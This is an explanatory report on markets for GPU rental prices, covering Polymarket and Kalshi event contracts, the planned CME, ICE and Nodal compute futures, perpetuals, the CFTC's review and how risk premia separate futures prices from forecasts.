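Polymarket's ladder for the H200's average rent in December 2026 has 13 rungs, 25 cents apart. Macro Markets, a site that displays Polymarket's prices, showed these figures on 5 December.

| H200 December average above | Price of "yes" (cents) | Traded so far |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 98.9 | $15,200 |
| $5.25 | 97.5 | $6,800 |
| $5.50 | 90.5 | $8,200 |
| $5.75 | 80.5 | $25,100 |
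| $6.00 | 66.5 | $351,200 |
| $6.25 | 51.5 | $485,300 |
| $6.50 | 32.5 | $437,900 |
| $6.75 | 23.5 | $344,000 |
| $7.00 | 17.5 | $38,500 |
| $7.25 | 12.5 | $20,600 |
| $7.50 | 7.5 | $11,900 |
| $7.75 | 3.5 | $24,100 |
| $8.00 | 2.5 | $19,300 |

The prices fall as the threshold rises, so they are consistent with one another. The area method gives an expected average of about $6.34. Because the thresholds are close together, the straight-line assumption can shift this estimate by at most 12 cents either way. The tails also have little effect. If the average would be $10 whenever it exceeds $8, the upper tail adds 5 cents.

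The median is about $6.27, and the rent is equally likely to land above or below it. The median is lower than the mean of $6.34 because the curve stretches further above the middle than below it. A laboratory would budget $6.34 for the average bill, or $7.25 if it wanted only a one-in-eight chance of running over.

EconoTimes gave an implied H200 price of $6.88 for 28 November. If the unnamed index behind it is comparable with Ornn's, traders expected December rents to average about 8% less, which would fit the reports of unsold servers and discounts. But two measures of the same chip's rent often differ by that much.

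### Polymarket's year-end odds

Polymarket also sells brackets, contracts that each pay $1 if the index finishes 2026 within a given range. A bracket is worth the difference between a contract that pays if the index finishes above the bottom of the range and one that pays if it finishes above the top. If the index has a 70% chance of finishing above $5 and a 30% chance of finishing above $6, the bracket from $5 to $6 is worth 40 cents.

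In mid-August, Armani found that traders gave the B200 a 65% chance of finishing the year below $6.00 and the H200 a 60% chance of finishing below $5.00. Ornn's index put the B200 at $6.17 and the H200 at $4.99 on 17 August, so traders leaned towards slightly lower rents. They did not expect a collapse, which would have been the clearest sign that companies had built too many data centres. They gave the B200 only a 5% chance of finishing below $3.50, and that figure had not exceeded 13% since the market opened in July.

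By early December, both of the likelier outcomes had become improbable. The B200 was at $8.92 on Ornn's index and would have had to fall by a third in less than four weeks to finish below $6. It had fallen almost that fast in June. For the H200, the December ladder implied about a 99% chance of an average above $5. The price on 31 December could differ from the average, but a finish below $5 would require a steep drop late in the month.

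Forecasts of 60% and 65% should each be wrong more than a third of the time, and the two chips' rents tend to move together, so two misses in one autumn are weak evidence against the market.

### Kalshi's forward curves

On 15 July, Kalshi launched forward curves for the B200, the H200 and the A100. Each curve plots the implied price of one GPU-hour at future dates. Kalshi's announcement, reproduced in Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* (2026), says the curves come entirely from its own weekly and monthly markets. An algorithm joins these contracts into a line that reaches up to a year ahead, according to The Next Web's *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power*.

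The announcement gives no formula, but any such algorithm has to reconcile contracts that cover overlapping periods. Suppose a monthly ladder implies an average of $5.20 over four weeks, and weekly ladders imply $5.00, $5.10 and $5.20 for the first three. The fourth week must then average $5.50 (4 × $5.20 − $15.30). If its own ladder implies $5.30, the algorithm has to resolve the conflict, perhaps by giving more weight to the contracts that trade more. Further out there may be only monthly contracts, and the algorithm has to estimate weekly prices from those.

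A smooth curve can therefore look equally reliable throughout, even when its later months are based on only a handful of trades. It would be more informative if it also showed how many rungs had traded for each month.

Kalshi offers the curve as a reference for private agreements between companies. Nobody can trade the curve itself, but those who want to fix a price can trade the underlying contracts, including in large blocks. The intended users are data-centre owners and cloud companies on one side and businesses that use a lot of computing on the other.

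According to Roberts, the curves Kalshi published in the summer suggested that rents would stay fairly constant. Traders may have expected new supply to match new demand, or they may have had little idea where rents were going and stayed close to the current price, as they mostly did in Allium's small early test.

On 15 September, Albergotti and Hoffman (2026) reported in *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker* that the government had ordered Kalshi to drop the curves, citing national security concerns. Kalshi still pursued the market, and in October it argued for separate H100, H200 and B200 contracts rather than one universal unit of compute, according to Bulusu (2026) in *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*. A forecaster can also calculate a point on the curve without Kalshi for any month with a traded ladder, such as December, for which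 Polymarket has an H200 ladder.

### How much money is behind the prices

Allium counted $4.4 million of trading in Kalshi's GPU markets through 27 July 2026 and $285,000 in Polymarket's. Kalshi's markets covered five chips and Polymarket's covered three. The Kalshi figure is notional volume, which usually counts each contract at its full $1 payout, so traders may have paid much less than $4.4 million.

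That money was spread over many contracts. *Kalshi's Nvidia Compute Markets Hit $4.4M* (2026), published by Benzinga, which has a data agreement with Kalshi, cites a Bloomberg Opinion column from 24 August that said "barely anyone" was trading compute and that Kalshi's most popular August market had drawn just over $100,000. Some of Polymarket's early markets were much smaller. The contract on an $8 B200 had attracted $697 from 36 traders, according to Struct, and the one on a $5.75 peak in May had attracted about $1,000 from 20. In markets that small, one person with a few hundred dollars can change the apparent probability.

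Trading volume across the 13 rungs of Polymarket's December H200 ladder totals about $1.8 million, more than six times the total for all of Polymarket's GPU markets by late July. But 91% of that volume is in the four rungs from $6.00 to $6.75. The $8.00 rung, which would matter most to a company worried about a price spike, accounts for about 1%.

These markets are still far too small for a large hedge. The laboratory in the earlier example needs 2.16 million GPU-hours, so each $1 rise in the hourly rent costs it $2.16 million. To cover that, it would need 2.16 million contracts that pay $1 each, roughly four times the 517,000 or so that traders on Kalshi held across all five chips at the end of July. Buying that many would push the price far above fair odds well before the order was filled.

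A market too small for hedging can still produce a useful forecast, since a few well-informed traders may be enough to correct an obvious error. But the potential profit has to be worth their effort, and a trader who spots a 5-cent error and can buy only 1,000 contracts earns $50.

### Kalshi or the exchanges

Kalshi says its curves are better than others because they come from people who lose money when they are wrong. Nicole Kagan, its head of research, argues that conventional finance has been slow to offer hedges because compute is sold through private deals between businesses and new chips keep changing what an hour of it is worth. Kalshi can list a contract on a new chip quickly, and she expects the resulting data to be useful to the rest of the financial industry. Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, predicts that compute will be a $10 trillion industry by 2030, with a futures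 market 10 to 15 times that size.

Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, told Roberts that Kalshi has only "a narrow lane". He thinks Kalshi lacks the infrastructure, and its traders lack the capital, to transfer risk safely in large volumes. Successful futures markets, such as the oil market, serve a huge base of institutions and individual traders, which CME and Intercontinental Exchange already have. Duffie expects companies that want a tailored deal to use swaps, private agreements in which a bank takes the other side.

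The two sides of an event contract put up the full $1 between them in advance, so neither can fail to pay, but this ties up a lot of capital. To hedge at 50 cents a contract, the laboratory would have to put up $1.08 million months in advance, and traders on the other side would have to put up the same amount. A futures exchange requires a smaller deposit from each side and collects losses daily. The same capital can then support far more trading, but the exchange must be able to cope when a trader can't pay.

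Duffie is probably right about large hedges, and Kalshi's own moves suggest that it sees the same gap. In August it brought back Jeff Bandman, a former senior official at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, to run a futures division. In November, The Information's *How Kalshi Is Spinning Up New Markets for Big Investors* described Kalshi's efforts to persuade big funds and companies to use prediction markets to protect against losses.

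A market can fail even when the industry is large and the exchange is established. Almonds are California's most valuable crop, but an attempt to launch almond futures on a West Coast exchange failed because the industry struggled to agree on a standard product and too few speculators took part.

Kalshi's main advantage in 2026 was that its contracts were already trading. Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, asked in August why his exchange's compute futures faced a long review when Kalshi already offered something similar. By September it was clear that CME would not get approval in time for its planned October launch, Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. The delay left event contracts among the few public sources of forward prices, even though they were too thinly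 traded for the companies with the most at stake.

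## Futures contracts on GPU rental prices

Futures could let AI labs and neoclouds hedge amounts too large for event contracts. Several US exchanges want to list futures on GPU rents, but none had approval by mid-November 2026, and trading can't begin before early 2027.

### CME's two contracts

CME, the largest US futures exchange, has the most detailed plan. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), a notice to traders dated 11 August, describes one contract for the H100 and one for the B200, on the same terms.

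| Term | H100 and B200 contracts |
|---|---|
| Size | 730 GPU-hours |
| Smallest price move | 1 cent per GPU-hour, or $7.30 per contract |
| Months on offer | The next 36 |
| Last trading day | Last business day of the contract month |
| Settlement | Cash |
| Exchange fees for non-members | $5.50 per contract to buy or sell, $1.35 at settlement |

Because 730 hours is one-twelfth of a year, a contract covers about one GPU for one month. Months range from 672 to 744 hours. A company that runs 100 GPUs throughout February uses 67,200 GPU-hours and needs only 92 contracts to cover them.

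At November's rent of $2.95 per GPU-hour, an H100 contract covers $2,154 of computing, which is small enough for a start-up with a few GPUs. The fees for buying a contract and holding it to settlement total just under one cent per GPU-hour.

The contracts settle in cash, so nobody delivers computing time. When a contract ends, the losing side pays the winning side an amount based on Silicon Data's index of on-demand neocloud rental prices.

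### A trade from purchase to settlement

Suppose the contracts are trading, and in January a start-up plans to run 100 H100s throughout June. It buys 100 June contracts at $3.00 per GPU-hour, covering 73,000 GPU-hours, or $219,000 of rent. It puts down a deposit, called margin, of perhaps $30,000 rather than the full $219,000, and the seller also puts down a deposit of about that size. A clearing house stands between them and guarantees payment to both.

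The exchange revalues the contracts every day. If the June price rises to $3.04 the next day, the start-up receives $2,920. If it drops to $2.97 the day after, the start-up pays $5,110. By the end, these payments add up to the difference between the final price and $3.00.

| | Final price $3.60 | Final price $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up's result on the futures | Gains $43,800 | Loses $36,500 |
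| Seller's result on the futures | Loses $43,800 | Gains $36,500 |
| Start-up's rent at the final price | $262,800 | $182,500 |
| Rent after the futures result | $219,000 | $219,000 |

Either way the start-up pays $3.00 per GPU-hour, plus $685 in fees, provided its own rent matches the index.

The timing of the payments can still cause trouble. If the June price falls to $2.50 in February, the start-up has to pay $36,500 about four months before it benefits from cheaper rent. If it can't, its broker closes the position, leaving the start-up without a hedge.

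The contract also doesn't reserve any GPUs. In a shortage like the one in March 2026, a profitable futures position would help a laboratory pay higher rent but wouldn't help it find GPUs to rent.

### One day's price or a month's average

The notice gives no formula for the final price, which could be the index's value on one day or an average over the month. CME's main rival, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), plans to settle its contracts on an average of daily values of Ornn's index.

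The difference between settling on the monthly average and settling on the last day's price is large if rents move late in the month. Suppose an H100 rents for $3.00 an hour for the first 25 days of June and $4.20 for the last five. A start-up that rents 73,000 GPU-hours evenly over the month pays $3.20 an hour on average, or $14,600 more than if the price had stayed at $3.00. A contract for the same hours, bought at $3.00 and settled on the monthly average, pays exactly $14,600. One settled on the last day's price pays $87,600, six times the start-up's extra cost. If rents had instead dropped to $1.80 for those five days, the start-up would have lost $87,600 on the last-day contract and saved only $14,600 on rent.

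Settling futures on an average price suits a service that customers use continuously, which is why electricity futures commonly settle on monthly averages. It's less suitable for a laboratory that will sign a one-year rental contract on a particular day, because the laboratory cares about the price on that day.

ICE had not set a launch date by late September, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기* (정, 2026). Nodal, the electricity futures exchange, plans to use Compute Desk's index of private deals. Nodal and another exchange, Architect, were still seeking approval on 18 November, according to *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026).

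Compute Desk's technology for settling deals in GPU time could allow physical delivery, which would help a laboratory facing a shortage. But the buyer and seller would have to agree in advance on the chip version, network, location and reliability. For example, a customer whose data can't leave Europe couldn't use a cluster in Texas to process it.

### Contracts that never expire

Perpetual contracts, or perpetuals, have no final settlement to keep their price close to the index, so they rely on regular payments between buyers and sellers. When the contract trades above the index, buyers pay sellers, which encourages people to sell and brings the price down. When it trades below, sellers pay buyers.

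In an invented example, the index is $3.00, the perpetual trades at $3.06, and each day buyers pay sellers one-tenth of the gap. That is 0.6 cents per GPU-hour, or $4.38 a day on a position of 730 GPU-hours. If the gap lasts 30 days, a buyer pays about $131, or 6% of the value of the computing covered. The buyer can't know the total in advance, so a perpetual protects a laboratory against changes in rent but doesn't fix its cost in June.

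Perpetuals are also less useful to forecasters. Monthly futures give a separate price for each month up to three years ahead, while a perpetual has a single price that stays near the current GPU rental price.

Perpetuals are more convenient than expiring contracts because a company that wants protection for an indefinite period doesn't have to replace its contract every month, and all the trading takes place in one contract instead of spreading over 36. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group linked to the crypto trading platform Hyperliquid, wants US regulators to allow compute perpetuals case by case, with standards for the indexes and for market surveillance, according to Srinivasan's *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals* (2026). In its filing of 20 October, the group also proposes contracts on token prices, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid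 Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026).

The legal status of perpetuals in the US is unsettled even for better-known assets. A CME subsidiary is challenging the approval of Kalshi's bitcoin perpetual, according to Law360's *CFTC Can't Withhold Records In Chicago Exchange's Perps Suit*. Crypto firms have launched related products anyway. In October, Injective, a blockchain network for financial trading, launched an index that lets traders take positions on the rental costs of five Nvidia GPUs (Bulusu, 2026, *Injective launches ‘Super Intelligence Compute Index’ tracking GPU rentals*).

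### Forward curves without futures

Silicon Data already publishes forward curves for the H100, B200 and A100 that extend up to 36 months, according to 杨's Chinese market report, *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. No exchange-traded GPU futures existed when the firm launched the curves, so they must be based on other inputs, probably rates in long rental contracts, dealer quotes, or a model of how rents fall as a chip ages.

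Rental contracts of different lengths contain some information about later prices. If a one-year contract costs $2.40 an hour and a two-year contract $2.20, the second year costs $2.00 an hour (2 × $2.20 − $2.40), ignoring interest. But sellers also cut the rate to secure a long commitment. Amazon's three-year rate for an H100 in September was less than half its on-demand rate, and most of that discount is surely a reward for commitment, not a sign that Amazon expects rents to collapse.

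A curve built this way may still be the best available guess for 2029. But it lacks the main merit of a futures curve, which is that users can trade at a price they think is wrong. Anyone budgeting from it should ask the publisher how many real deals or firm quotes support each month's price.

### The regulator's review

The CFTC has to be satisfied that a futures contract is "not readily susceptible to manipulation". An exchange can either certify to the CFTC that its contract meets this and other requirements, or ask the CFTC to approve it. The dates of CME's review fit the approval route. Under that route, the CFTC has 45 days to review the contract, can take another 45 if it raises novel or complex issues, and can take longer only if the exchange agrees.

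| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | CME and Silicon Data announce their partnership |
| 11 August | CME sets 5 October as the first trading day, subject to review |
| 21 August | CFTC publishes a request for comment on compute derivatives |
| 21 September | CFTC extends its review of CME's contracts to 9 November |
| 20 October | Comment period closes |
| 4 November | CME agrees to a further 60 days |
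| 8 January 2027 | The 60 days end, if they run from 9 November |

*AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, attributes the September extension to "novel or complex" issues. Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026) reports that the request for comment drew more than 100 responses.

The November delay is known mainly from leaks. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), published on 11 November, relays reports by The Information and the Financial Times. The CFTC asked CME to postpone again voluntarily, and CME agreed in a letter of 4 November on the condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. The CFTC had not announced the extension and planned further meetings with index publishers. The Financial Times described the extension as at least 60 days, so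 approval is unlikely before January and could come later.

US officials have backed the idea despite the delay. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 recommended improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics could access it. *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (Kutler, 2026) quotes the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, as saying that a new commodity market "will power the intelligence economy". A person familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that the regulator wanted to get the market right from the start and would not let Wall Street rush it.

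In late October, CME's Terrence Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). His complaint about Kalshi's similar product, which Bautzer reported, is partly fair. Kalshi is also a regulated exchange, its contracts settle on a private company's index too, and a false index value would also cheat its customers. But the buyer of an event contract can lose only the purchase price, and Kalshi's GPU markets are still small. A futures market large enough for neoclouds and banks would give someone much more reason to distort the index.

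### What the CFTC asked

The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) states the regulator's preliminary view that the rental market is fragmented and that prices form mainly in "opaque bilateral transactions". Most of the money is spent through private agreements, so the CFTC asks whether an exchange should be allowed to settle contracts on data that the regulator may be unable to observe or verify. It also asks whether anyone has audited the transaction data.

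A few large suppliers may be able to influence GPU rental prices, and the same companies may supply data to the index and trade the futures. The CFTC wants to know what would stop a cloud company from changing its posted rate, moving capacity on or off a marketplace that the index covers, or timing its deals to influence the index.

A GPU provider could gain on its futures by cutting a price that counts toward the index. In a hypothetical example, an index is the simple average of 15 neoclouds' posted on-demand rates. One of them has tens of thousands of GPUs on long contracts but only 500 available on demand. It has sold 50,000 futures contracts to protect itself against lower rents, so it gains when the index falls. If it cuts its posted rate from $3.00 to $2.40 per hour, the index falls by 4 cents and its futures gain $1.46 million (50,000 contracts × 730 hours × $0.04).

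The cut costs the neocloud just $36,000 over five days, because only 500 GPUs rent at the lower rate. A 20% cut would also pass the 33% filter in CF Benchmarks' draft rules.

| Futures sold | Gain from a 4-cent fall | Cost if settlement uses the last day (five-day cut) | Cost if settlement uses the average (30-day cut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $1,460,000 | $36,000 | $216,000 |
| 5,000 | $146,000 | $36,000 | $216,000 |

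Averaging makes the scheme six times as expensive, but a neocloud with 50,000 contracts still profits from it. A limit of 5,000 contracts makes the scheme unprofitable under averaging but not under last-day settlement, so the two protections work best together. This limit would also stop an honest neocloud from hedging more than 5,000 GPUs. The CFTC asks how an exchange should estimate the available supply of compute to set such limits, and whether exchanges should have to arrange access to data from every marketplace and cloud company that contributes to an index.

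Andrawes Bahou, Compute Desk's chief executive, warned that an index of on-demand and short-term deals is very likely to be manipulated, because the markets are small and moving their prices costs little. Bahou sells a rival index based on private invoices, but the arithmetic above supports the warning. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, thinks compute futures are useful in principle but sees a problem with the index. Piskorski says related companies in a thin market can trade with each other to create an impression of demand. An index of completed deals would record those trades as real ones, so replacing posted rates with transaction prices doesn't remove the risk.

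### Is a GPU-hour standard enough to trade?

Even an honest index might be a poor basis for futures if the product keeps changing. H100 contracts listed in October 2026 would have extended to September 2029, when the chip will be seven years old. Unlike oil traders, GPU traders have to move to a new product every two years. An exchange can list a contract for each new chip, but trading has to build up again each time, and a company that hedged with contracts on the old chip may need the new one.

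Obsolescence is manageable if customers keep renting old chips, as they have with CoreWeave's A100s. Futures prices can also account for falling rents, since a buyer in 2026 will offer less for a 2029 contract than for next month's. It is more doubtful that enough people will trade the distant months to make those prices informative.

A more serious objection is that GPU-hours are not a standard unit. The usual reply is that cash settlement doesn't require identical GPU-hours, only a benchmark that tracks users' costs. A laboratory that pays $1.20 above the index is fully protected as long as that gap stays constant, because its rent and the index then rise and fall by the same amount.

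The reply is correct, but the record so far is mixed. A laboratory that hedged with SemiAnalysis's composite index in October 2025 and signed a one-year H100 contract the following March would have paid 65 cents more per GPU-hour and lost 4 cents on the hedge. CME's futures follow a different index, but that index also measures on-demand rents, while most rentals run for at least six months. The futures should therefore work better for companies that rent by the hour from neoclouds than for laboratories with long rental contracts. They may add risk for hyperscaler customers who pay a fixed list price.

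Nvidia's dominance raises another doubt about these futures. The company decides when new chips arrive and how many it will try to sell, and its employees and largest customers learn of changes before other traders do. Oil is a partial precedent, since its futures trade in enormous volumes even though a group of governments coordinates output. But oil has many more producers, and buyers can switch between them, while software written for Nvidia's chips often needs work before it runs well on others. However, dozens of cloud companies, rather than Nvidia, set rents directly, and they raised H100 rents even as Nvidia shipped a faster generation.

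Computing time can't be stored. An hour in which a GPU sits idle is lost, so nobody can buy cheap GPU-hours in a glut and sell them in a shortage. This weakens the usual link between current and future prices but doesn't rule out futures. The CFTC compares computing time to electricity, which companies must also use as they need it and which has had futures for decades.

### Speculators and almonds

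Hedgers' needs rarely match exactly. An AI lab may want to buy June futures on a day when no neocloud wants to sell them, so a speculator has to take the other side for a while. Almond futures failed partly because too few speculators did this.

Compute futures have made more progress in attracting speculators. 金融界, citing Bloomberg, reports that Jump Trading has set up a team to trade compute with the firm's own money and plans to quote prices in CME's contracts. DRW, an investor in Silicon Data, intends to use three trading teams. These firms can profit from entering early, and their presence should make it easier for an AI laboratory to get a price, at least for the nearest months.

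Agreement on a standard product, which the almond industry also lacked, is further off. CME, ICE and Nodal have each chosen a different index, so a neocloud selling on one exchange doesn't trade with a laboratory buying on another, and money is split among several thin markets. CME's condition that rivals must wait could help concentrate trading in one contract, but it would favour the exchange that filed early over the one with the best index. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that supports the futures, told the CFTC that without a US market, trading may move to scattered or offshore platforms.

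## Why a futures price is not simply a forecast

If June futures on the H100 trade at $3.00, traders don't necessarily expect an H100 to rent for $3.00 in June. For a good that people can store, such as copper, the futures price depends mainly on today's price and the cost of holding the good until delivery. Nobody can store a GPU-hour, so expectations matter much more for compute. But the futures price also includes a payment for bearing risk, which can put it above or below the price traders expect.

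### Buy now, store, deliver later

Suppose a tonne of copper costs $10,000, interest is 5% a year and a year's storage costs 1% of the price. Anyone who needs copper in a year can borrow $10,000, buy the metal today and keep it in a warehouse, for a total of $10,600. The one-year futures price should therefore be

futures price = spot price × (1 + interest + storage) = $10,000 × 1.06 = $10,600.

If the futures price is $11,000 instead, a trader borrows money, buys copper, stores it and sells a futures contract. A year later the trader delivers the copper for $11,000, pays the $10,600 of costs and keeps $400, whatever copper is worth by then. If the futures price is only $10,200, a company with spare copper sells it for $10,000, earns $500 in interest, saves $100 in storage and uses a futures contract to buy the copper back for $10,200. The company also gains $400. Traders repeat these deals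 until the gap closes.

The second deal works only for a company that can do without its copper for a year. A factory that would have to shut down if it ran out will keep its stock even when selling would be profitable. *Fast, Reliable, and Error-Bounded Option Pricing with Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard commodity formula, which accounts for this by subtracting a "convenience yield", the benefit of having the good at hand.

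The formula doesn't include next year's expected price. If traders start to expect $12,000, they buy copper now, and today's price rises along with the futures price until the two are about 6% apart again.

### Why this fails for compute

The blogger shuaiyao (2026), in *CME's compute futures*, explains why neither trade works well for GPU-hours.

A trader who thinks June futures are too expensive can't buy GPU-hours today and deliver them in June. The nearest substitute is to rent June capacity in advance. If a neocloud offers it at $3.00 per GPU-hour and the futures trade at $3.60, the trader can rent the GPUs, sell the futures and sublet the GPUs in June. The profit is 60 cents per GPU-hour if the sublet rent matches the index. But the neocloud may fail to deliver, and the trader has to find tenants for the whole month.

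The trade is even harder when futures are too cheap, because nobody lends GPU-hours that a trader could sell now and return later. Only the few customers that have already booked June capacity and can cancel it could do something similar, by cancelling, buying the futures and renting again in June.

These trades can stop futures from drifting very far from the price of advance rentals, but advance rental prices are themselves based on guesses about June. The relationship that remains is

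futures price = expected later spot price + risk premium.

The premium can be positive or negative. Its sign depends on whether buyers or sellers are keener to avoid risk.

### Who pays for protection

Suppose everyone agrees that in June an H100 is equally likely to rent for $2.00 or $4.00 an hour, so the expected rent is $3.00. A neocloud has 1,000 H100s to rent out, or 730,000 GPU-hours, and must cover $1.9 million in loan payments and running costs. It earns $2.92 million if the rent is $4.00, but only $1.46 million if the rent is $2.00, in which case it can't pay its lender.

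The neocloud might reasonably sell futures at $2.85, which guarantees it $2.08 million. On average it gives up 15 cents an hour, or $109,500 in total, to avoid default. A speculator who buys the contracts earns that 15 cents on average in return for risking a loss of 85 cents. The premium is therefore minus 15 cents, and $2.85 read as a forecast is 5% below the expected price of $3.00.

An AI developer that sells subscriptions at a fixed price might need the same 730,000 GPU-hours and have $2.4 million to spend. A rent of $4.00 an hour would ruin it, so it might buy futures at $3.15, which would fix its bill at $2.3 million. It would then pay 15 cents an hour more than the expected rent, and the futures price would be 5% too high as a forecast.

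If the neocloud and the developer want to hedge the same amount, they can trade with each other at about $3.00. A premium appears when one side wants to hedge more than the other and has to attract speculators to cover the difference.

GPU owners have strong reasons to hedge. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report from July, describes lenders that refuse to finance a neocloud unless a creditworthy customer has signed a long contract or someone else guarantees the income. Nvidia has begun offering such guarantees. In the report's example, a neocloud rents out a GB300 for $6.75 an hour in the first year, and Nvidia guarantees $3.68 of that. In return, Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 difference, or $1.23 an hour. Its share averages about 18% over six years. Much of that pays for access to a loan, not only for protection,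 but it suggests that owners will give up a lot of income to avoid a collapse in rents.

Nishball and colleagues also argue that a neocloud renting on short terms should expect to earn slightly more, on average, than the six-year fixed price of about $4.00, because it takes the risk that rents will fall. The fixed price should therefore be slightly below the expected rent, making the premium negative.

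GPU owners have begun to hedge in private. Bulusu (2026), in *Hyperbolic executes first customised OTC option to hedge Nvidia B200 GPU rental*, reported in November that the compute platform Hyperbolic had protected $5 million of rental revenue, with Luxor Technology taking the other side. Far more owners may hedge if lenders start to accept hedges in place of long contracts. According to Compute Desk's *Financial Markets Will Unbundle the Neocloud*, this happened with power stations, which banks first financed only against a long purchase agreement with one utility and later against a forward curve and a hedge. Compute Desk sells an index for such hedges, and concedes that no lender had yet financed a neocloud this way. If lenders did, owners would sell futures in bulk and the futures price would fall, even if nobody had changed their forecast of rents.

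The buyers' side is harder to judge. The largest laboratories have long contracts, and companies that own their GPUs don't need futures to lock in their rent. *Hedging and Vertical Integration in Electricity Markets* also treats ownership as an alternative to forward contracts. The buyers most exposed to rising rents are probably companies that run models for others. According to Nishball and colleagues, these companies won't sign contracts longer than a year.

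This suggests that whether futures trade above or below the expected rent may depend on how far ahead they settle. Companies without rental contracts could push futures that settle in the next few months above the expected rent, especially during a shortage. Owners with long loans would find few natural buyers for futures that settle in three years, so those would probably trade below it.

A downward-sloping curve is therefore ambiguous, because it can reflect a payment for risk as well as an expected fall in price. The usual reading, given by MBI Deep Dives, is that the curve slopes down "because everyone expects it cheaper later". If the H100 rents for $2.95 now and the one-year futures price is $2.40, traders might expect a price of $2.40, or they might expect $2.65 and demand 25 cents for taking on the owners' risk.

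### What electricity markets show

Electricity is the closest well-studied case, because it too is expensive to store. Bessembinder and Lemmon (2002), in *Equilibrium Pricing and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Forward Markets*, built a model in which generators and retailers set the forward price between them. Generators switch on costlier plants as demand grows, so the spot price climbs steeply when demand is high. Retailers buy at the spot price and sell to their customers at a fixed one. Both dislike uncertain profits. The resulting price has the form

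forward price = expected spot price − a × variance + b × skewness,

where a and b are positive numbers. Variance measures how widely the spot price may vary, and skewness measures how far it leans towards sudden spikes.

In a mild month, an electricity retailer earns more when demand is high, because it sells more power at a profit even if the spot price is a little higher. It has little need for protection, while generators still want to sell forward, so the forward price falls below the expected spot price. In a peak month, a price spike forces the retailer to buy the most power when it loses money on every unit, so retailers compete for forward contracts and push the forward price up.

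The table shows both cases using invented prices per megawatt-hour, with a = 0.02 and b = 0.0003. Skewness here is the average cubed difference from the expected price.

| | Mild month | Peak month |
|---|---|---|
| Possible spot prices | $30 or $50, equally likely | $50 (90% chance) or $150 (10%) |
| Expected spot price | $40 | $60 |
| Variance | 100 | 900 |
| Skewness | 0 | 72,000 |
| Premium | −$2.00 | −$18.00 + $21.60 = $3.60 |
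| Forward price | $38.00 | $63.60 |

The model therefore predicts that forward prices will be too low as forecasts when expected demand is low and demand risk is moderate, and that the premium will grow as demand rises or becomes more variable. In early data, Bessembinder and Lemmon found the largest premiums in summer. *The Price of Power* also found that the premium had a very large effect on forward prices in a young wholesale market. In some years, forward prices were too low for the mild months between the seasonal peaks, as the model predicts.

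The formula has less support than the general idea. *Forecasting of volatility and risk premia in electricity markets* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that variance and skewness may help predict the premium without having the meaning Bessembinder and Lemmon gave them. Forward prices have exceeded later spot prices in many deregulated power markets, and economists still disagree about why.

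In *AI Token Futures Market*, Xing (2026) applies the model to a proposed market in AI tokens and expects a positive premium once demand becomes more variable and prices more prone to spikes. GPU rents also tend to spike. In the earlier example of a short-term market with 10,000 GPUs, demand for 3,000 more raised the rent by 69%, while demand for 3,000 fewer would lower it by 51%. A developer with fixed-price subscribers also resembles a power retailer, because when usage is high it has to rent more GPU-hours at a higher rent.

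The comparison with power markets has limits. Power prices can spike to over 100 times their normal level and quickly drop back, while a GPU shortage can last for months. Power traders can also learn what premium to expect each summer, but GPU shortages don't follow the seasons.

### What a GPU's price implies about future rents

Although nobody can store GPU-hours, people can buy the machine that produces them. A GPU is a claim on all the hours it will ever run, so its price should be close to

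value = sum over all years of (forward rent − running cost) × rented hours ÷ (1 + interest)^years.

The table uses an invented five-year forward curve. As in the earlier cost formula, the owner rents the GPU out for 7,008 hours a year and pays $0.40 an hour to run it.

| Year | Forward rent | Income after running costs | Value today at 6% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | $18,200 | $17,200 |
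| 2 | $2.40 | $14,000 | $12,500 |
| 3 | $1.90 | $10,500 | $8,800 |
| 4 | $1.50 | $7,700 | $6,100 |
| 5 | $1.20 | $5,600 | $4,200 |
| Total | | | $48,800 |

The interest rate is lower than the 10% in the cost formula because an owner who sells every hour forward no longer bears the risk of falling rents. For example, Nishball and colleagues report that CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, compared with about 10% on its unsecured bonds.

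If all five forward rents fall by 20%, the GPU's value falls by 25%, to $36,700. The value falls by a larger percentage than the rents because running costs stay the same. If only the last three years' rents fall by 20%, the value falls by 11%. News about a chip due in two years can therefore lower the value of today's GPUs before it affects today's rent.

If the GPU costs $40,000 installed, a company can buy it, sell its hours forward and gain $8,800. As more companies do this, GPU prices rise or forward rents fall. But the planned CME contracts reach only three years ahead, so the company can't use them to lock in the last $10,300 of the value. It also needs a building with power. If the GPU costs $60,000, the opposite trade is almost impossible because nobody can easily borrow a GPU to sell. Companies stop buying instead, and the gap between the GPU's price and the value of its hours may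 last.

This link also constrains only the total of the forward rents, so the rent for one June can be far too high if the rents for other months are too low. And the GPU's price includes the same risk premiums as the forward rents, so it can't show what traders expect.

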